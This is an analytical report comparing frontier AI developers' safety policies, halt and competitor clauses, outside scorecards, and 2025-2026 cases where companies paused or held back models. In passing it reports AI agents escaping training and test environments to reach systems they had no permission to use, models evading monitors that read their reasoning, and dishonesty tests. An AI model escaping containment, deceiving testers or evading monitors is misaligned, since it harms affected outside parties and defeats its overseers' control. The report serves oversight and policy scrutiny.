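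No one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR also assessed Anthropic's acceleration in October. It estimated that capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on the assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

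On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The definition allowed this because it included the word "expect". Declaring early counts in the company's favour, since it could have waited for its measurements to pass 2 beyond doubt. That would have taken longer because such measurements lag behind the research.

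The declaration's requirements are less clear. Anthropic's plans for this stage include ambitious security projects, systematic assessments of alignment, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. None of these plans involves a halt. Appendix A could add one, but it applies to a highly capable *model*, whereas Anthropic declared the threshold met because of the pace of its overall progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models it refers to or say when they will arrive. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the filing whether the appendix had begun to apply, or which cell of the table Anthropic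 thought it was in.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic defends version 3.0 as an answer to a collective-action problem, a situation in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. The public cares about the total risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others trained and deployed models without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

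This is a good argument against an unconditional halt clause, and the payoffs of the race described earlier support it. It is less persuasive as a defence of version 3.0, because a competitor clause could leave the judgement about rivals to someone outside the company, or require Anthropic to stop if its rivals agreed to stop too. A developer could also keep making the same argument however dangerous the models became, by replying that a worse company was close behind.

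Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* relays the company's own assessment, which credits earlier versions of the policy with strengthening Anthropic's safeguards and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York later wrote the idea of such a framework into law. But the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had acted slowly. Without that agreement, a halt clause that depends on an agreed trigger is hard to operate. The laws slightly weaken the case for the change, though, because they showed that one company's example could still influence others.

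Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, supported the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself irrevocably. The sample wording in his 2024 primer had also included an exception for competitors, so his view on this point has not changed much. According to Mowshowitz, though, Karnofsky now thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

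Some people had understood the policy very differently. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another comment disputes that Karnofsky has been consistent, since he wrote a report in favour of if-then commitments. These are recollections and opinions, but they suggest that many of the people who relied on the promise were unaware of the warning about rivals.

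Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. Anthropic goes further in its current policy, describing the previous one as a commitment to bring the risks of its models down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description overlooks the footnote in version 2.2, which supports Karnofsky's account. A careful reader of that version should have understood it as a promise to stop alone, unless Anthropic changed the policy altogether or decided that a rival's conduct justified weaker safeguards.

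Whether withdrawing the promise counts as breaking it depends partly on whether people had acted on it. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on when making important decisions, and that this makes future cooperation harder, both among companies and between companies and governments. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to keep its word, which is better than announcing it halfway through a forbidden training run. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before anyone could learn whether it would have kept it.

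The flood plain case is a close parallel, because the promise had already brought its benefits and the sacrifice was still to come. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models had not reached one of the triggers. The timing does not prove that it wanted to avoid a halt, since the collective-action argument would have been just as good a year earlier. But Anthropic still has to explain why it found the argument convincing only when the clause might soon have required a halt.

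In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz treats the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and concludes that its central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He adds that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep the world safe, so by its own account anything less should be insufficient. This criticism is slightly unfair, since one company may be unable to make a whole industry safe. It applies more strongly to a leading company, which can at least follow its own recommendations while it is ahead. Mowshowitz cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who would see a failure to do so as a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

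The dispute returned when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic" on 18 November 2026, the day before trading began. Its supporters included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it quietly retreated from earlier commitments. "Quietly" seems inaccurate, since Anthropic published the rewritten policy and a changelog. The complaint about reputation is more serious, because a company can keep benefiting from a promise it has withdrawn if people haven't heard about the withdrawal.

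In October, Amodei had answered a similar charge from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who listed version 3.0 among the reasons to doubt the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Amodei replied with a list of his own, including Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, its delay of the Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices required substantial sacrifices, and they are evidence that Anthropic is willing to give things up for its stated aims. But most of them are sunk costs in Fearon's terms, so they don't make it any harder for the company to carry on the next time its safeguards are late.

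## Other developers' policies and the outside scores

Other companies besides Anthropic also promised to stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

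This is a halt clause with no exception for competitors. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, so how strict the pledge is depends on the framework the company then writes.

By December 2025, only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six did both, as the Seoul pledge requires: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Anthropic has since narrowed its commitment.

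### Four policies side by side

The table compares the four frontier developers other than Anthropic. The OpenAI column describes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the Google column describes version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The entries for Meta and xAI show their policies as METR described them in December 2025.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
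|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, or AI self-improvement | Set levels of ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, and stealth | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Benchmark scores for malicious use and loss of control |
| **Halt clause** | No deployment at High without safeguards; development also halts at Critical | No wide release until risk is acceptable; further development depends only on security | Development stops if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | Covers deployment but not development |
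| **Competitor clause** | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones | May take rivals' models and security into account | Implied by "uniquely" | Not among the elements METR compared |
| **Misalignment condition** | Safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, at High cyber ability | A level for stealth and awareness of being tested | None | Loss of control is one of two risk categories |
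| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not named | Some form of oversight | Some form of oversight |
| **Amendment** | Same process as other decisions; review at least yearly | Periodic review | Has an update procedure | Has an update procedure |

### What "High" and "Critical" require

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also have been impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and it must either strike immediately or be impossible to stop once under way. Harms that build up slowly therefore fall outside the framework. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm.

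Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches High if it significantly increases a danger that already exists. In biology, this means giving someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may build such a model but must protect its weights during development and may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

A model reaches **Critical** if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In April 2025 it had not yet specified those safeguards, so for each Critical threshold it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had.

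A fair reading of OpenAI's framework is that the halt ends once the company has written a standard and met it. Taken literally, the halt provision requires only that the standard be written, but the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that actually minimise the risk during development. OpenAI would still be writing the standard while it had a model awaiting approval that was already Critical, or close to it. Everyone involved would then have a reason to choose an interpretation that lets them carry on, as Schelling warned about vague threats.

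OpenAI's self-improvement threshold bears most directly on alignment, and it is high. OpenAI would count a model as Critical if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of a step that shrinks to four weeks, which implies that it originally took about twenty. If the step took ten weeks, the pace of progress would have doubled. Anthropic's threshold begins to apply at roughly that pace, but OpenAI's speed criterion would still be far from met.

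The faster pace must also last "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have built about three more generations of models before it could confirm that the first had crossed the line. The superhuman research scientist is meant to give earlier warning, but OpenAI does not quantify "superhuman".

In September 2026 OpenAI also wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement should not be pursued "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. This has the same weakness as Amodei's promise to stop, because outsiders can't tell whether the condition has been met. An auditor could at least measure the five-fold threshold.

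### How OpenAI guards against misalignment

OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment itself. Like Karnofsky, it starts from what a model can do, then asks for evidence that a model with that ability would not cause severe harm on its own. OpenAI can argue one or more of five things: the model can't act autonomously, it has good values, it reliably follows instructions, monitors would catch it, and it lacks the access it would need to cause the harm.

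The framework suggests evidence for each. To test monitoring, for example, red-teamers can train an agent to be as hostile as they like and see how often the monitors detect it. The draft commitment above uses the same kind of test, but OpenAI asks only for "high recall" and gives no percentage.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 text, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, a subject the previous version had covered in one sentence. But it found that OpenAI mostly didn't state how confident it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is fair for the safeguards but a little harsh on the framework as a whole, because the duty to halt at Critical is clearer than most of what other companies have published.

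The post also describes an odd gap in OpenAI's table of requirements, where only High ability in cybersecurity leads directly to safeguards against misalignment. High ability in self-improvement leads only to stronger security for the weights. So unless it also had High ability in cybersecurity, a model that gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a skilled engineer could help build its successors without OpenAI having to show that it isn't sabotaging them. OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a possible response for any High model that can also act alone for long periods, but it had not yet made this a firm part of the thresholds.

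OpenAI dropped two lower levels, Low and Medium, in the same revision. Mowshowitz accepts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that these levels required little, but thinks they helped people compare models and see how far each was from danger. Without them, outsiders learn that a model is below High but not whether it is close.

### When a rival goes first

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

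This is stricter than Anthropic's current text when a developer can't tell what its rivals are doing. In that case OpenAI's full safeguards stay in place, while Anthropic has no duty to delay. By its own account, OpenAI is often in that position. According to InfoCom, it complained in November 2026 of having to make costly choices about safety without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

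OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards ahead of the rival's is worth less, because OpenAI could keep it with very weak safeguards if the rival had none. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the overall risk has risen.

Comparing one developer's risk with another's also makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one, but each misaligned model adds a separate danger. If two models each had an independent 5 percent chance of escaping human control, to use an invented figure, the chance that at least one would escape is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. The second model almost doubles the risk, even though the first was already dangerous. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and misalignment.

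### Who decides at OpenAI

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision.

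The people who decide on model releases also decide on changes to the framework. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and the leadership approves it, with no waiting period. Altman could therefore approve both a change to a rule that would have prevented a model's release and the release itself, although the board could overrule him on either.

Outside experts take part only if OpenAI asks them. It will have third parties test a model if a suitable tester is available, the work is feasible, and OpenAI considers deeper testing warranted.

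### The legal framework and the missing rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. It sets a lower threshold for harm than the older framework. A risk qualifies if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

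It also has a scale for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework lacks. At the second of three tiers, a model performs roughly as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitors that read its reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an attempt to escape control.

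But no tier has a fixed consequence. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it decides what is acceptable by judging the evidence as a whole. It's hard to see what evidence could make a third-tier model acceptable, since the tier is defined as the point where monitoring has stopped working. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

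OpenAI's new document for regulators does not contain the words "halt further development". When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. OpenAI's strongest promise to stop is therefore in the framework, which it writes for its own purposes, while the regulatory document contains only the promise not to deploy. If OpenAI materially changes the regulatory document, it must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days after the update, so the public may not learn of a looser rule until a month after it takes effect.

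On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This was late by OpenAI's own standard, since it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it still referred readers to the 2025 framework.

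The rewritten text does not appear to have been published by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described the new procedures in more detail. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

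Parts of this are stricter than the 2025 framework. OpenAI now believes it should have structured safety documentation before continuing *any* frontier reinforcement learning run, whereas the framework required safeguards during development mainly at the Critical level. OpenAI also says it relies on containment because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm."

The new arrangement is a weaker commitment, though, until OpenAI codifies it. The November post describes OpenAI's current practice, so the company could change it in January without breaking any rule. The post says decisions "may be" reviewed with the advisory group, whereas the 2025 framework gave that group a defined role. OpenAI is honest in calling full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but the company would not have to stop if it failed to produce them.

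It is also somewhat unclear who will do the work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check whether the team was closed or reorganised.

### The Charter's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's oldest conditional promise, in its 2018 Charter, is very different from all of these. The company worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

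A competitor clause normally loosens a company's duty when a rival is close. The Charter instead requires OpenAI to stop racing when a rival is ahead. If two leading developers both made this promise and kept it, the one behind would join the one ahead, and neither would need to cut corners to win.

OpenAI can easily avoid keeping the promise because it decides whether the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and a company will rarely think that of a longtime competitor. The promise also depends on a forecast that nobody can check. Even people who work on AGI disagree about when it will arrive, so OpenAI could always estimate the rival's chances at 45 percent, too low to trigger the promise. OpenAI is not known to have ever invoked the clause.

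OpenAI's current leaders seem to want companies to keep competing under shared limits instead. In their November proposal for common thresholds, Altman and Brockman wrote that they believe in "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Shared limits would keep careful companies from falling behind without requiring any of them to stop competing. That is more realistic than expecting a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue to join its competitor, but it leaves the Charter's promise with little practical meaning.

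### Google's conditions for going ahead

Google defines **Critical Capability Levels** for dangerous abilities, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. In April 2026 it added lower **Tracked Capability Levels** for harm that is significant but not severe. It tests models for early warnings, and sets "alert thresholds" low enough to flag a model before it reaches a critical level between full assessments.

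Under the framework, Google must reduce the risk of harm from misuse to an acceptable level before it gives outsiders access to a model, but not before it uses the model internally. If a model can automate AI research, Google must also reduce the risk to an acceptable level before high-risk internal use. In both cases, further development depends only on how well Google guards the model's weights.

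That is reasonable for misuse, since people can't get weapons advice from a model they can't access. It is less reasonable for misalignment, because a misaligned model may do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It is unclear whether Google would treat a test like OpenAI's as "high-risk internal" use or as further development.

Google's security condition includes a competitor clause. The company recommends a level of protection for model weights, but it may decide that a lower level is adequate if other developers apply the same level to similar models. Two developers with the same weak security could each cite the other. When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may also consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available. Google's text is better drafted than OpenAI's on this point because it leaves that consideration out of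 its list for AI research and misalignment, where, as the arithmetic above shows, it would make less sense.

Google justifies taking its rivals into account by arguing that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant company adopts them. Anthropic made the same collective-action argument for version 3.0 of its policy, but Google built it into its framework without first having to withdraw a widely known promise.

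The new tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" comes closest to a trigger for misalignment. A model reaches it if Google can't rule out that the model's abilities significantly undermine human control. Google may still go ahead if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second route lets Google argue from the model's apparent good character, although models at this level are by definition the most able to fake it.

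*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, calls this level arguably the most important one to get right and finds its definition vague. The reviewer thinks the update improves the framework overall, especially by dealing with risks earlier and strengthening security against insiders. But Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when its teams disagree, and it promises to involve outsiders only "as needed".

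It is hard to hold anyone to a framework that doesn't name a decision-maker. If OpenAI made a bad decision, the public would at least know that Altman had approved it.

Google reviews the framework at least once a year, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, seven to nine months apart. The GovAI reviewer notes that version 3.1 was the only one without a press release.

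### Meta and xAI

Meta's halt clause was among the plainest that METR quoted. Meta promises that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. If a rival has already released something equally dangerous, Meta's model is no longer unique and the duty to stop may never arise, so Meta hardly needs a separate competitor clause.

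Meta's framework, as METR described it, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Less than a year later, Zuckerberg argued that companies have a natural incentive to align their models. He may be right, but at the end of 2025 Meta's written policy would not have required it to stop for a misaligned model unless the model also crossed a threshold for cyberattacks or weapons.

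xAI did include loss of control, and it relied on numbers more than most companies. In the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework, it set a maximum rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. To be deployed, a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases. This is a published criterion that anybody can understand and that a tester could check, which is more than OpenAI or Google offers on misalignment. But a model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed.

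A precise figure is useful only if the company chose it because it marks a difference in risk. xAI also said that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which leaves it free not to use them. METR found no condition under which xAI would halt development.

### Scoring what the policies promise

METR's comparison records what each policy contains, not how good it is. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tried to measure quality in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to the same twelve companies. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

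One of the most common failings was that companies did not specify the level of capability at which they would pause development. This and METR's finding that eight companies had conditions for halting development can both be right, because a company can promise to stop if it cannot contain a risk but not say which test result would show that. METR would count the promise, while SaferAI would mark the company down for the missing threshold.

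A young industry will do badly against standards that aviation developed over decades, and some of the criteria may not suit AI, so the low scores should be interpreted cautiously. The 52 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because it compares companies with what their competitors had already put in writing. Anthropic and Google have also replaced their policies since SaferAI scored them.

### Scoring what the companies did

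*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) examines whether sixteen companies kept eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The promises included testing models before release, protecting weights and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and gave points for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

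The companies did worst on protecting their weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The scores depend on what companies published, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, while one that published a reassuring page might score well. The study is a useful measure of how far companies let outsiders see that they had kept their word, but it did not measure whether they had kept it.

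The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies on both their written policies and their conduct in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, from safety frameworks to current harms. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company did better than a D for "existential safety", which includes having a credible plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. A single grade can hide the difference between policy and conduct, which matters most here, because a company can raise its average with a well-written policy that it has never had to follow.

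These scores can't show that a company would honour a halt clause, because hardly any company had faced the condition that would trigger one when it was graded. Graders also see mainly what companies choose to publish. They can't see a worrying test result that a company kept private, or a model that employees used for months before anyone outside knew it existed.

OpenAI's framework, for example, lists AI monitors that supervise agents as a possible safeguard, and a grader could fairly have given it credit for that. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that broke out in July 2026, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The public learned this only because the attack had an outside victim and OpenAI then explained what had gone wrong.

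### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Even when the facts are public, people may disagree about whether a company broke its word. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March 2025. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller technical report at the end of April. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They argued that the public should have had the safety information when the model came out.

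Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers. It had also labelled the March version experimental and said it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

Under the Seoul text, companies should be transparent about how they carry out their commitments, but it sets no deadline for a report on a particular model, so Google can claim to have complied with its wording. The critics have the better case about its purpose, because people could already use the model in March, and labeling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous. If Google had found a serious risk, the public would have heard about it weeks after people were first exposed to it.

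The dispute was about paperwork that was a few weeks late, and one sentence defining "deployment" and setting a date could have prevented it. Version 3.1 of Google's framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, with an exception for low-risk releases, such as releases to a small group of trusted testers. That would settle when Google has to test a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not when it has to publish the results.

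## What developers did when a condition came due

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI several times added safeguards, slowed training or held back a model, citing safety. These events are better evidence than any policy text of how a developer behaves once a promise becomes inconvenient. They can be compared on five points: whether the developer stated the condition in advance, whether the condition came true, what the developer did, what it gave up by doing so, and whether anyone outside the company could check.

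Timing separates a **kept condition** from an **improvised pause**. In a kept condition, the developer publishes the trigger and its response beforehand, then carries out the response when the trigger applies. In an improvised pause, the developer stops without an earlier rule requiring it, usually because something has gone wrong, and decides along the way what will end the pause. Legislators have less reason to accept improvised pauses in place of a rule, because the next one depends on how the same executives feel about the next incident, though stopping without an obligation may well be more admirable.

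Most of the improvised pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents got out of their restricted training and testing environments and reached systems they had no permission to use.

| | Stated in advance? | Did it come true? | What the developer did | Known cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025** | Yes | Unproven, but treated as true | Released a model with stronger safeguards | No announced delay | Misuse safeguards only |
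| **OpenAI, biology, July 2025** | Yes | Unproven, but treated as true | Released a model with stronger safeguards | No announced delay | Misuse safeguards only |
| **OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026** | Yes, in disputed words | Treated as true | Released the model, allegedly without one set of safeguards | No announced delay | Published texts only |
| **OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026** | Yes | Yes | Slowed development, then released the model | Delays, but no sum given | Little |
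| **OpenAI, training pause, summer 2026** | Only for Astra | Suspected for Astra | Stopped some training for two weeks | Delays, but no sum given | Little |
| **OpenAI, training pause, September 2026** | Only for single activities | No general condition | Stopped frontier training for 11 days | A competitive cost, by its own account | Fixes not verified |
| **OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026** | In general terms | Yes, by its own account | Held back the model | A lost or late release | None known |
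| **Anthropic, pauses reported in August 2026** | No | No condition | Stopped some tests and training for several weeks | Not known | None known |
| **Anthropic, delay announced in November 2026** | No | No earlier condition | Moved pre-training from November to January | At least six weeks | Evaluators with limited access |

### Safeguards that were ready on time

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models, so it acted as if the condition had been met. It added classifiers, smaller models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers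 about weapons, and tightened access to the model's weights.

Anthropic kept its condition here and erred on the side of caution. Its policy still contained a halt clause at the time, but Anthropic never had to invoke it because the safeguards were ready when the model was. Outsiders could test some of the safeguards, since anyone with an account could try to trick the classifiers. They could not inspect the security of the model's weights, and Anthropic had narrowed its standard for that security eight days earlier. It therefore remains unclear whether the company met the condition as first written.

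OpenAI reached a similar point two months later. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it described how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. As a precaution, it treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Safeguards were in place at launch, as the framework required. Readers had known what to look for since the June notice, about a month earlier.

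Both companies acted before they had proof that their models had reached the trigger, which is the purpose of Karnofsky's safety margin. But because neither company had to establish whether its model had reached the trigger, outsiders did not find out either, and they learned little about whether the trigger was set at the right level. A company also gives up little by issuing a precautionary rating when its safeguards are ready, and the rating may even help advertise how powerful the model is. These two cases are good evidence that a published trigger gets a company to prepare, but hardly any evidence that the company would wait if its preparations ran late.

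### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI also had warning of its next threshold. Bloomberg Government reported that in December 2025 the company was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk, and was strengthening its models for defensive cybersecurity work. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

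Under OpenAI's framework, High ability in cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against a misaligned model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of skipping them for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied breaking its rules. It read the requirement as covering only models that can also work alone for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could.

OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters meant. A misaligned model is more dangerous if it can work for hours unsupervised, and the framework mentions long-range autonomy elsewhere. But OpenAI's April 2025 table of requirements linked these safeguards to cybersecurity ability alone. OpenAI had ten months before the release to correct any error in the table, but it settled the question in its own favour only once a finished model depended on the answer. Schelling's advice to leave little room for judgement is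 meant to prevent this. The July incident showed that the danger these safeguards address is real, but it does not show who was right in February.

The Midas Project had no access to OpenAI's systems, but it could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published both a rule and an account of the model, and anyone could compare the two. Nobody could have made such an accusation if OpenAI had promised only to take misalignment seriously. A clearer rule would also have settled whether the accusation was correct.

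### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI faced the condition that its framework treats most severely. By then it had a lot to lose, because it had already trained the model, Astra. The training run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

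On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it said so publicly the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also set up monitors to read Astra's reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training, and to alert a team that could interrupt it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework. The slowdown may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

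But the framework used the word "halt", and OpenAI only slowed down. On a strict reading, it should have stopped developing Astra altogether until it had specified the safeguards for a Critical model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described security requirements that the company had "defined and started implementing" over the preceding weeks. A significant number of Astra workloads were on hold, but others had met the new requirements and continued.

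OpenAI could answer this in two ways. It could say that the work it allowed had to meet the new controls, and that the halt is meant to get such controls in place. That is a good answer if the controls were adequate. It could also say that the halt applies to a model that *has* reached Critical, whereas in August OpenAI had only failed to rule this out. That answer is less satisfying, because OpenAI itself decides when a suspicion is strong enough to rate a model Critical.

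On 1 September, OpenAI announced both that it rated Astra Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm from a release. Officially, then, it never had a Critical model without the safeguards to release it. A company can always arrange this if it chooses when to issue the rating and when to declare the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's promise did have some force, because in the preceding 25 days it chose to delay parts of Astra's development and release on a suspicion that the model was Critical. But the framework's plainest halt clause has still never stopped a model that OpenAI had formally rated Critical.

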